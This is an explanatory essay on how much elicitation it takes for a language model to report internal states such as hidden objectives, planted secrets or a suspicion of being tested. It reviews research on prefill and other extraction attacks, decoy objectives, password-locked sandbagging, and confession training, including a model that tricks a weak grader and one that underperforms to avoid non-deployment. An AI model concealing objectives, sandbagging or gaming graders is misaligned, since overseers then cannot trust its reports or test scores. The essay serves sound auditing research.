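# What an AI model could report about itself, defined by the elicitation it takes

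## What it means to say a model could report a state

A language model is a neural network that produces text a fragment at a time, computing many numbers for each fragment that users don't see. Some patterns in those numbers amount to internal states, which may include a goal the model acquired in training or a representation of the current conversation as a test. Self-report means learning about such states by getting the model to describe them. Developers and outside auditors would like to rely on it because asking a model is easier than reverse-engineering it. But a model can have a state and never mention it, and researchers then disagree about whether it could have done so. Much of that disagreement comes from different assumptions, often unstated, about how much work the examiner may put in to get the report.

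In an invented case, a company's model sometimes internally suspects that it is being tested, and the company knows which conversations trigger this suspicion. Four examiners want to find out whether the model could report it. Ana has only a chat window. She asks, the model answers "no", and she concludes that it cannot report the state. Boris can also write the opening words of the model's answer. He begins it with an admission, the model fluently continues with reasons, and he concludes that it was hiding something. Chen may train the model a little. After a few hundred labelled conversations, it answers correctly on new ones, so Chen thinks it could report the state with some help. Dalia doesn't question the model. She trains a second system to translate the model's internal numbers into English, reads in the translation that the conversation looks like an evaluation, and thinks the other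 three had no need to question the model.

All four examined the same model. Ana, Chen and Dalia each use "could" in a defensible sense, but Boris has found nothing.

### State, effect and report

Whether a state is present in the network, whether it affects what the model does, and whether the model can report it are separate questions. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and asked each one whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing. Yet in the two models Ferrara studied most closely, a simple classifier reading the internal numbers told altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave practically the same "no" every time, but its confidence in that answer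 dropped when Ferrara had altered its computation, so the alteration affected the model's output even though the model did not report it.

The classifier's success shows that a simple rule can extract the information from the network, but it doesn't show whether any later part of the network uses that information.

States also differ in how long they last. A suspicion of being under test comes and goes with the conversation, so an examiner can compare the same model with and without it. A hidden objective is a lasting disposition, stored in the model's weights (the parameters that training sets) and present in every conversation whether or not anything triggers it. The examiner can't observe the same model without the objective, and so needs a comparison model, ideally a twin that went through the same training minus the objective. Such twins are available for planted models, which researchers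 train to have a known secret or hidden behaviour so that they can test audit methods. There is usually no twin for a model that a company is about to release.

The "no" in Ana's chat window could result from concealment, inability or default denial. Concealment means that a working route leads from the state to a report, but training, instructions or the model's own aims stop the model from using it. Inability means that there is no working route, even if the state is present and affects behaviour. Default denial is a trained habit of answering "no" to questions about inner states generally, with no aim of hiding a particular one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces something like this habit to a group of internal features in Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. These features push the answer towards "no" unless evidence of a disturbance suppresses them. A model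 with such a habit may or may not have a working route from the state to a report.

### A definition with the effort written in

The examiners need a sense of "could" that has the effort built into it. The following definition supplies one:

A state is reportable at budget *b* if some procedure that uses no more than *b* makes the model's reports distinguish the state's presence from its absence better than the controls do.

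A procedure is everything the examiner does between receiving the model and reading the reports, including any training. The elicitation budget *b* limits the examiner's access to the model, how many queries and training examples she may use, how many parameters she may train, and how much of the answer she may know beforehand. A(p) is how well the reports under procedure p separate the two conditions, and A(c) is the same score for the best control. The state is reportable at *b* if some procedure p within *b* has A(p) > A(c).

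Interpreting a model's report depends heavily on the controls. Ferrara's sham runs put the same questions to the model with nothing altered, which exposes a model that answers "yes" to everything. Random disturbances, tuned to disrupt the output about as much as the real alteration does, expose a model that detects any kind of damage but has no access to the particular change. This tuning is difficult, and Ferrara achieved a close match for only one of the eight models. Finally, a text-only observer, a second copy of the model given only the visible text, shows how well an outsider could do by inference.

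Comparing a model's reports with those of a text-only observer addresses a concern that predates these experiments. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Christiano and colleagues distinguished a "direct translator", which reports what a model internally represents, from a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence they can see. The two give identical answers whenever the visible evidence supports the correct conclusion. A report that is more accurate than the text-only observer's contains information that the visible text did not supply.

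Controls also reveal when a question gives away the answer. If an examiner writes the suspected secret into the prompt, a control model with no secret may well repeat it, which raises the control score along with the score of the model being tested.

### Four thresholds and the tools they use

Budgets vary by degrees, but experiments cluster around four levels, and it is convenient to call these thresholds.

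In plain prompting, Ana's method, the examiner asks directly in ordinary words, without pressuring or changing the model. In adversarial prompting, the examiner designs inputs to get past a refusal or denial. Boris used a prefill, writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Prefills also have legitimate uses. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* begins the model's answer with a statement that it has detected a foreign thought, then lets the model name the thought. This tests whether the model can identify the thought, separately from whether it will report noticing anything.

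Light fine-tuning is a small amount of further training. The examiner often leaves the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Ferrara trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 800 examples, half with an alteration and half without.

Decoder training means training a separate system, the decoder, to turn a model's activations into words. Activations are the numbers that the network computes at each layer for each fragment of text. They change with every input, whereas the weights are fixed once training ends, so a passing state has to show up in the activations if it shows up anywhere. Because the decoder produces the words, calling them the model's report stretches the usual meaning of the word. The definition allows this so that the same kind of score can be used at all four thresholds.

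Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one fact from the activations, such as whether Ferrara had altered the run. A logit lens needs no training. It takes activations from a middle layer and applies the step the model normally uses at the end to choose its next word, which shows which words would rank highest if the network stopped there. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations that represents a concept. Researchers often compute one by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. Adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs is called injection. This is useful because the examiner then knows which state is present.

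### Scoring a report

The hit rate, H, is the share of state-present trials in which the model reports the state. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of state-absent trials in which it reports the state. H is of little use without F. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Gemma3-27B, which had not been trained as an assistant, reported an injected thought in about 40% of the trials that contained one and 42.3% of the trials that did not. The assistant version, at one injection strength, detected only 10.8% of injections but had no false positives, so its reports are much better evidence of an injection.

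Two summary scores combine the rates. One is d′ (d-prime), which comes from the psychology of perception:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the area lies. When H equals F, d′ is zero, even if both are high. The formula gives infinite values at rates of exactly 0 or 1, so analysts adjust such rates slightly away from these limits. With this adjustment, Ferrara's adapter, which made no errors on 200 new trials, scores 5.15 rather than infinity.

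The other is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen state-present trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen state-absent one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. If the reports are bare yes-or-no answers, AUROC equals (1 + H − F)/2. AUROC can also take graded reports, which sometimes reveal more than yes-or-no answers do. Ferrara's Qwen model scores 0.500 on its yes-or-no answers and 0.647 on the confidence attached to them.

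The numbers in this table for the four examiners are invented. Each examiner runs 100 trials with the suspicion present and 100 without it. A reader who sees only the conversations and guesses which of them are tests scores an AUROC of 0.600.

| Examiner | Threshold | H | F | d′ | AUROC | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Plain prompting | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.500 | Not shown |
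| Boris | Adversarial prompting | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.510 | Not shown |
| Chen | Light fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.875 | Yes |
| Dalia | Decoder training | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.93 | 0.925 | Yes |

Boris got a confession in 90 of 100 trials, and the rate was only two percentage points lower when there was nothing to confess. That difference is well within the noise for a sample of this size. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a similar example. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will give the right answer to 23 + 34, but this is not evidence that it can add.

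Chen's result also needs care, because the 0.600 came from a reader with no training, while Chen's model had several hundred labelled conversations to learn from. The model might have learned only to recognise test-like wording, and nothing about its own state. A fair control would be an ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples. If that classifier reached 0.870, Chen's 0.875 would be almost no evidence that the model could report its own state.

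### What "could" commits an examiner to

Under the budget definition, saying that a model could report a state means that a working procedure for eliciting the report exists. Harding and Sharadin call the corresponding view of capabilities orthodox. On that view, a model can do something if it reliably does it under some background conditions. They think this counts too many coincidences as capabilities, and they prefer to say, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". That may be a better account of capabilities, but it seems awkward for self-report. Whether a silent model is failing to try is what distinguishes concealment from inability, and a definition shouldn't settle that in advance. The budget definition therefore keeps the orthodox form and relies on controls to rule out coincidences.

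It is easier to show that a model can report a state than to show that it can't. One procedure that works is enough to show that the model can do so with that much elicitation, while a failure counts only against the procedure tried and perhaps similar ones. Ferrara's negative result is very firm. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' reports reached an AUROC of about 0.5007, and a statistical test put any advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. Yet the same Qwen model, with its adapter, correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials in a test of one kind of alteration. Whether the adapter revealed an existing ability or created a new one is a separate question. The negative result applies only to plain prompting, and more trials with the same questions would not have extended it to other methods. This is why the table says "not shown" instead of "no".

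The budget has several dimensions, so the four thresholds are not strictly ordered. If one budget is at least as large as another in every dimension, whatever is reportable under the smaller is also reportable under the larger, because the same procedure is still allowed. But real budgets often can't be compared this way. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and time to work on it, and argues that these do not appear to substitute for one another. Some backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) remain very hard to detect from the outside, even for an evaluator who has the whole training set.

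A company may sell fine-tuning through an online interface without showing customers any activations, which gives an outsider Chen's access but not Dalia's. A researcher who may read activations but not change the model has the reverse. A logit lens takes almost no compute, but an examiner with only a chat window cannot use it. The amount of data needed also does not rise in the order of the thresholds. Ferrara's probes each trained on 144 sets of activations, while the adapter trained on 800 examples.

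In practice, evaluators have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Lack of prior knowledge is perhaps the limit people most often overlook. To label his training conversations, Chen had to know which of them contained the suspicion. An examiner looking for a hidden objective that nobody has guessed can't label conversations this way, so she can't use Chen's method as it stands, however much computing power she has.

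The existence claim also creates a statistical problem. An examiner who can try many procedures will tend to report the best one, and the best of many useless procedures looks useful. Suppose she tries 100 wordings, each on 50 state-present and 50 state-absent trials, and the model answers "yes" or "no" at random. The wordings' AUROCs will then average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but the best of the 100 will average about 0.63. Ferrara found the same effect when retraining the Qwen probe on shuffled labels to see how well it could do by luck. The largest departure from chance accuracy was 12.5 percentage points among 5 retrainings and 22.9 among 200.

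The remedy is to choose the procedure on one set of cases and score it on another. For capability tests, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends that evaluators improve their methods on a development set and take the final score from a separate test set. They should treat a much higher score on the development set as a sign that they have fitted the method to the tasks. Fresh cases are easy to find for passing states. Ferrara, for example, scored the adapter on 100 directions of alteration that were absent from its training. Fresh cases are harder to find for a single model with a single secret, because rephrasing the question still tests the same secret. The held-out cases have to be other secrets, preferably in other models.

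### Where the idea came from

The practice of tying what a model "can" do to the effort it takes to elicit it developed in tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that fails to write malware in such a test might lack the skill or might be holding back. *Password-locked models*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed deliberately building models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Other researchers were linking to the post by August 2023. The models were meant to stand in for a deceptive model that underperforms on tests, and also for a company that hides its model's abilities from auditors. Fine-tuning is the obvious way to bring out hidden abilities, but the post warned that it can also teach new ones, so success after fine-tuning may overstate what the model could do before. The post suggested restricted forms of training that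 might bring out existing skills without adding many. By March 2024, METR was recommending a password-locked model as one way for evaluators to check their own procedures.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues ran the main experiments that May. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), they trained models to imitate a strong model when a password was present and a much weaker one when it was absent, then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. The budget definition derives directly from their vocabulary. A model *exhibits* a capability if it performs well on representative inputs, and it *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt cannot supply the capability itself, so it may ask a model to translate like a professional but may not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is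 *hidden from* a given party if that party does not know the prompt that brings it out. Greenblatt and colleagues recognized that, under these definitions, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since there might always be a prompt that nobody has found.

Light fine-tuning mostly removed the locks. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked performance in others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and needs no demonstrations, was less reliable. It worked on code when the weak behaviour produced occasional correct answers, but on mathematics the locked model's early attempts were so poor that there was little to reward.

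It is uncertain how far this applies to models that nobody locked. In a small-scale comparison, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models given it later. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a password lock may be far simpler than whatever mechanism would hide a capability naturally. They also did not try to harden their models against jailbreaks, so the experiments provide little evidence about adversarial prompting.

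Later work tried to measure the effort. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a latent capability and an absent one can look exactly alike before training, and it proposes measuring in bits how much usable information training puts into a model. Using that measure, *Bits That Count* finds that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, in many cases a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trainable parameters instead, and finds that training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap under study. Such results are a reason to treat "light" as a measurable quantity, and to be wary of calling fine-tuning light merely because the adapter is small, since even a small adapter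 has vastly more than 100 parameters.

Elicitation has since become routine in official testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* sets out how the institute runs such work, with an agreed baseline, a pilot study and precautions against test material leaking into the method. Research on self-report adopted the practice of planting something in a model and trying to elicit it, but plants secrets instead of skills. The scoring was harder to adopt because false positives are more likely. A model is very unlikely to write a program that passes its tests by luck, so capability testers can rely largely on hit rates. But a model can confess in one sentence whether or not it has a secret, so an examiner who has not measured the false-positive rate cannot tell true confessions from false ones.

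## Secrets that models are trained or told to keep

When researchers train or tell a model to keep a secret, they know that its silence is concealment. An examiner who concludes that the model cannot report the secret is wrong, so researchers can use such models to test which thresholds lead to that mistake. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of model with planted secrets to compare methods in this way.

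### Three secrets and an auditor

The secret-word model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word but won't reveal it. Cywiński and colleagues made it by training Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 300 conversations in which it gives hints and 150 in which someone demands the word and it declines. The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints. Separate versions hide "gold", "moon" and "flag".

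The encoded-instruction model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question and a new secret instruction in every prompt, such as to answer in the style of a telegram. The instruction is written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into characters most people can't read. The model learned to obey the instruction and never to reveal or decode it.

The gender model was trained on 500 questions whose best answer depends on the user's sex, such as how much iron the user needs each day. One version's answers always suit a woman, and the other's always suit a man. Both versions decline to answer when the user asks what gender they assume the user is.

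A refusal to reveal a secret means little if the model has none, so Cywiński and colleagues tested whether each model uses what it hides. They asked the secret-word model to think of any word and hint at it. They gave the encoded-instruction model 20 instructions it had not seen in training, and the gender model 400 two-option questions in which one option was right for women and the other for men. The original models, without the extra training, scored at or near chance. The models trained to keep secrets did about as well as original models given the secret in their prompts.

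The auditor in these experiments is a language model smaller than the one it examines. It reads one question, one answer, and whatever a given method produces, then guesses the secret. It is told what kind of secret to look for, which is more help than a real audit would typically provide. It gets one guess at the word or the gender. For the encoded instruction, it gets five guesses, and GPT-4 grades how close the best one is in meaning. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor for this task that cannot decode Base64, since otherwise it could have read the secret directly from the prompt.

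### Which methods brought the secrets out

The auditor does badly when it sees only the models' answers to what Cywiński and colleagues call direct questions. Some of these are plain questions about the secret, and others are tricks, such as a false claim to special authority. The models with planted secrets had been trained on refusals of such requests, so this baseline is already partly adversarial prompting.

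Two other methods within the same threshold, the prefill and having the model write the user's side of the conversation, did far better. The theory behind the second is that training teaches the model to keep the secret when it writes as the assistant, but not when it writes as the user. Both methods need more access than a chat window gives. The table gives the auditor's scores in per cent, as Cywiński and colleagues report them; guessing would score 50 on gender.

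| What the auditor sees besides the first answer | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| An answer after many examples of secrets given away | 2 | 18 | 56 |
| A prefilled answer | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| A turn written as the user | 7 | 97 | 98 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Words closest to the activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |

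(A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into many features, each of which comes with a short description of what it seems to respond to.)

Unlike Boris, who obtained only a confession, the auditor here has to get the content right, and the correct answer differs between versions of the model. Cywiński and colleagues average the gender scores over the male and female versions, so a prefill that always produced "female" would score 50. A score of 95 means the answers depend on which version is answering.

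The prefill scores partly reflect selection. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings on the gender model with a separate set of validation questions. Success ranged from 45% to 88%, with six openings below 60%. They scored the best one on fresh questions, but they could identify it only because they knew the secret. An auditor who didn't know the secret could easily pick an opening that does little better than chance. The choice of opening mattered much less for the encoded-instruction model, where every opening scored at least 98%.

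None of the methods in the table elicited the secret word. After a prefill, the model seldom refused but usually named a wrong word, sometimes "secret", which could easily be mistaken for cooperation from a model that didn't know the answer. Cywiński and colleagues raised the success rate dramatically by combining the prefill with a request for the word in another language. The translation request achieved little without the prefill because the model kept refusing. They think training had suppressed the particular English word as well as teaching the model to refuse, so overcoming the refusal wasn't enough. They regard this as a quirk of how they trained the model. It still counts as concealment, though this wasn't apparent from the earlier failures at this threshold.

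### Why activations did not always contain the secret

Reading a model's activations should get around both obstacles, and it did on ordinary requests. When the user asked the secret-word model for a hint, the auditor found the word 42% of the time from the hint alone and 84% of the time with the logit lens. When the user asked direct questions, the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate only from 1% to 4%.

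Cywiński and colleagues' explanation is that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without retrieving it. The network has to compute something about gold to hint at it, but it can decline a request for the secret word just by recognising the request. The word remains in the weights, but the activations for that conversation may contain no trace of it.

The results for the other two secrets fit this account. With sparse autoencoder descriptions, the auditor scored 85% on gender with ordinary requests and 87% with direct ones. The closest-words method scored 49% and 52%, respectively, on the encoded instruction. Cywiński and colleagues read the activations for gender at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's question, and those for the instruction at the encoded string. The model processes both before it begins an answer, whether or not it then refuses. For the secret word, they read the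 markers that open the model's own turn, where there may be nothing to find unless the model is about to use the word. An examiner who reads activations, with a trained decoder or a simpler method, may therefore learn more from a question that makes the model use its secret than from a question about the secret.

Cywiński and colleagues also ran these tools on the original model as a control. On that model, the logit lens lowered the auditor's score on the secret word from 42% to 19%, because irrelevant words misled the auditor. So the gain on the model with the planted secret came from something training had added.

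In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on material connected with their secrets. This left the models' activations generally biased towards the secret, so tools that read activations looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. For the current version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Each secret still comes from a single round of fine-tuning, and they warn that secrets which emerge over a long training process may be spread more widely through the network and be harder to read.

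### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

Another approach keeps the secret the same but changes how readily the model discloses it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) gives GPT-4.1 a secret objective in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes and the user doesn't see. In one of four tasks, the model arranges travel for conference visitors under orders to favour American Airlines, though its flights cost far more. In another, it tutors a user while trying to obtain the user's email address. The other two involve sharing a user's location and passing on a suspicious link. Each system prompt also includes an instruction to keep the objective confidential. In control runs, the model gets the ordinary job without a hidden objective.

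Li and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on an unrelated task. They used each of 385 school-level factual questions twice, once with a correct answer from the assistant and once with a wrong one, which made 770 examples. In the next turn, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Because the training covered both of the assistant's turns, the model learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them.

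Afterwards they questioned it about its objectives. Their main score is F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are correct. With equal numbers of hidden and control runs, as here, it can be written in terms of the hit rate H and the false-positive rate F:

F1 = 2H / (1 + H + F)

F1 alone can make a model look more accurate than it is, since a model that always admits to a hidden objective scores 0.67. Unmodified GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 with a false-positive rate of 0 to 1%, which implies that it admitted to about 96 or 97% of the hidden objectives.

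The question's wording mattered a lot. Questions about secret objectives worked best, and questions about honesty or compliance scored between 0.81 and 0.89, but two questions about harm scored only 0.32 and 0.55. Li and colleagues point out that an overpriced flight is not obviously harmful, and suspect that ordinary safety training has also made the model reluctant to describe itself as harmful.

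It is easier for a model to admit that it has a secret objective than to describe it. For each task, Li and colleagues listed three details, such as the name of the favoured airline, and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of ten interrogations. They recovered between 28% and 100% of the details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task. They recovered none from GPT-4.1 without the training, even when they wrote an earlier turn for it in which it admitted to a secret objective.

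That prefilled turn is a weak baseline, however, because it ends before the model's next answer begins, whereas a prefilled response supplies the start of the answer itself. OpenAI's interface did not allow prefilled responses, and Anthropic's allowed them but not fine-tuning, so Li and colleagues could not compare the two methods on one model. On Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, a prefilled response recovered every detail in all four tasks. But Claude also disclosed more than GPT-4.1 when simply asked, up to 40% of the details. These results therefore don't show whether a prefilled response would have worked on GPT-4.1, and the 0% is not evidence that adversarial prompting fails in general.

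Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when the model has a decoy to offer. Li and colleagues added one to the system prompt, an innocent secondary objective that the model could name if it revealed that it had one. The fine-tuned model revealed as many true details as before in three of the four tasks, and mentioned the decoy in 10 to 32% of interrogations. With Claude and the prefilled response, recovery of the true details fell by 40 to 48% in three tasks, and the decoy came up in nearly every interrogation. The prefilled words commit a model to naming some objective, and the decoy completes the sentence as well as the true objective does. An examiner who did not know about the decoy would have counted those answers as successes.

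### What the training changed

The 770 examples contain nothing about airlines, email addresses or hidden objectives, so the model did not learn from them what it later disclosed. The examiner can therefore prepare the data without first guessing the secret, which is an advantage over the training that Ferrara and Chen used. The natural reading is that GPT-4.1 could describe its objective all along, and that the training made it willing to.

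Variations on the training support this reading. In one, Li and colleagues used very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 reliably gives the same wrong answer, so the model's belief differs from the truth. When they trained it to disown these answers, which was factually correct, the training mostly failed to carry over to hidden objectives. Much of the effect returned when they trained it to stand by the answers, as it believed them. The training seems to transfer a habit of reporting what the model itself believes.

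The confessions could also result from reduced obedience to the system prompt, which contains both the objective and the order to conceal it. Li and colleagues tested this with 247 prompts in which a system instruction conflicts with a user's request, none involving lies. Obedience to the system instruction fell from 72% to 61%. They traced the fall to the training in giving false answers and think reduced obedience contributes to the confessions but is not their main cause.

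An 11-point drop does look too small to explain a change from almost no admissions to almost total admission. But when the training taught only the admissions and left out the false answers, the model stayed obedient and most of the effect on hidden objectives disappeared, as we would expect if disobedience were the explanation. The hard questions provide better evidence against that explanation. Both versions of the data contained the same kinds of true and false answers to these questions, but differed in what the model then said about those answers. If false answers alone had made the model more willing to admit things, both versions should have had that effect. In another test, reversing only a tenth of the admissions weakened the result.

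The larger limit on the inference is that the objective was readable text in the model's context, a few thousand words earlier, and GPT-4.1 can repeat what it has read. In an experiment run for a different purpose, Li and colleagues had ordinary GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks, then questioned the fine-tuned model with those transcripts as its context. The fine-tuned model had not pursued an objective itself, yet it scored 0.90 on the main question, compared with 0.98 on its own transcripts. A model can therefore get most of the detection score by reading the instructions and reporting them honestly. The fine-tuned model did recover fewer details from the other model's transcripts, and it became vulnerable to decoys.

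GPT-4.1 was also used as a monitor, reading the visible record of each task for signs of misconduct without seeing the instructions. By contrast, it scored 0 in three of the four tasks, though Li and colleagues had deliberately picked tasks that monitors find hard. So the confessions drew on something beyond the visible behaviour, most obviously the system prompt.

The conclusion that the model was concealing something is therefore secure, but this was an easy case. The experiment shows that light fine-tuning can overcome an order to be silent, but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, not that a model could describe an objective it had absorbed from training and never seen in words. The encoded-instruction model is a weak example for a similar reason, since its secret is in the prompt and the original Llama model could already decode some Base64. The secret word and the user's gender are harder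 cases because the model had to report something that existed only in its weights.

As a side effect of the method, the fine-tuned model also gave false answers 39% of the time on new questions like those in its training. When Li and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step, it did no worse than GPT-4.1 on three difficult benchmarks. An auditor could train a copy for questioning and leave the deployed model alone, but would then get the weaker results just described. Chaurasia, Tan and Li discuss the same side effect in a spring 2026 follow-up, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*. "Off policy" here means that the mistakes a model learns to admit are not its own. The finding in their title seems at odds with the earlier result, in which training on admissions alone did little, so it is still unclear which part of the method makes it work.

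### Confession as a separate output

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) applies a related idea in reinforcement learning. It describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, on request, produces a second output after its answer to the user. In this confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. This grade does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated. The grader can also work without a record of what the model did, so developers can use the method in ordinary training as well as in staged tests.

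OpenAI reports an average 4.4% chance, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess. This seems to be a share of all test cases, which would make it depend on how often the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in half of them, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

A model could fool the grader that rewards its confessions, and OpenAI tested this with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. When asked for sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write sentences of other lengths and put those numbers after them, and the grader accepted them. The same grader scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

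*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing how often honesty and deception are rewarded. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes its tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward. In the confession, a lie might still succeed 50% of the time, but a model that can point to its own trick will convince the grader more often, so honesty earns more reward. A reply on LessWrong, under the heading *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, accepts this for present models but doubts that it will last, because a false "this is fine" can be as hard to check as the original work, and once a model can predict which false statements will pass, telling the truth has no special advantage. This seems right, and it matters most for the capable models that auditors worry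 about.

The confession results are weaker evidence about concealment than those of Li and colleagues. Nobody had told GPT-5 Thinking to hide anything in its confessions, and OpenAI attributes most of the misses to real confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. In cases where the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often called the misbehaviour a failure instead of saying it was unsure. The model may have become more honest or more thorough.

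Results apparently got worse on one of their tests, which concerned sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it would admit to having submitted wrong answers but often left out that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases. For anyone interested in internal states, they are closer to plain failures, because the wrong answers are already visible and only a self-report could supply the reason for them. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a confession with a fixed form may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

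### How far the effect extends

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of honesty techniques on a much more varied collection of dishonest models (32, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*). Simple methods did best, according to a summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. Fine-tuning on general honesty, without mentioning the particular lies, raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion that willingness can transfer from unrelated material. But about a third of the answers remained dishonest, which suggests that their near-perfect detection score is at the favourable end of the range.

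The same comparison also includes a result that took much less elicitation. Without retraining, models trained to lie could often classify their own statements as lies when asked separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. This score can't be attributed to self-knowledge, because there was no text-only observer for comparison.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that detectors fine-tuned to recognise lies barely beat prompted ones in its harder tests, and that larger models with only a prompt often beat both. It also noted that a lie detector assesses assertions, while a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. For example, the secret-word model is telling the truth when it refuses by saying "I can't reveal the word".

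All of this assumes that the planted models are concealing something, which Cooney, Africa and Irving challenge in *Did you lie?*. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex. *Did you lie?* examined seven families of planted models and mostly found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The builders had usually checked only the models' behaviour.

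If a model lacks the hidden belief it was trained to have, an examiner's failure to elicit that belief wrongly counts against the method. This problem matters more as collections of such models grow. Anthropic's AuditBench, for example, has 56 models with implanted behaviours. Cooney and colleagues address the problem with 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they verified in the models' written reasoning. There is also fairly good evidence that the models of Cywiński and colleagues know their secrets, because each passed a test that required the secret, and the secret word that did not appear in English responses did appear in other languages.

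## Learned habits: asking plainly, then training the model to describe itself

Models aren't told to hide most of the habits they pick up in training. For example, a company might reward a model for answers that people like, and the model might learn to flatter, with nothing in its context that describes the flattery. An examiner who asks about the habit is testing whether the model can describe something that exists only in its weights. Li and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1 couldn't test this, because the model could read its objective in the system prompt.

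### What plain questions bring out

Sometimes a model can report a learned habit when simply asked. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, with no description of the habit in the data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to make risky decisions that called itself "risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. Another model, trained on insecure code, could state that the code it writes is insecure, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

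*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes how Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. When asked for these weights as numbers, the models reported them accurately without seeing their own choices. Random weights make a good test because a model can't work them out from general knowledge about AI.

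A model trained to seek risk may call itself "risk-seeking" without drawing on any information about itself. Wang and colleagues obtained the same self-description from a model whose only fine-tuning was a single vector added to its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this as a sign of an introspective mechanism, but a constant push towards risk might make the model choose both the risky lottery and the word "risk-seeking". The habit would still be reportable under the budget definition, because the model's answer differs from that of a twin without the habit. But the examiner couldn't expect the same success with a habit that is inactive while she asks about it. Wang and colleagues did find that self-description is severely limited when only a narrow trigger sets off the habit, as Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) note in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors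 with Task-Specific Self-Reports*.

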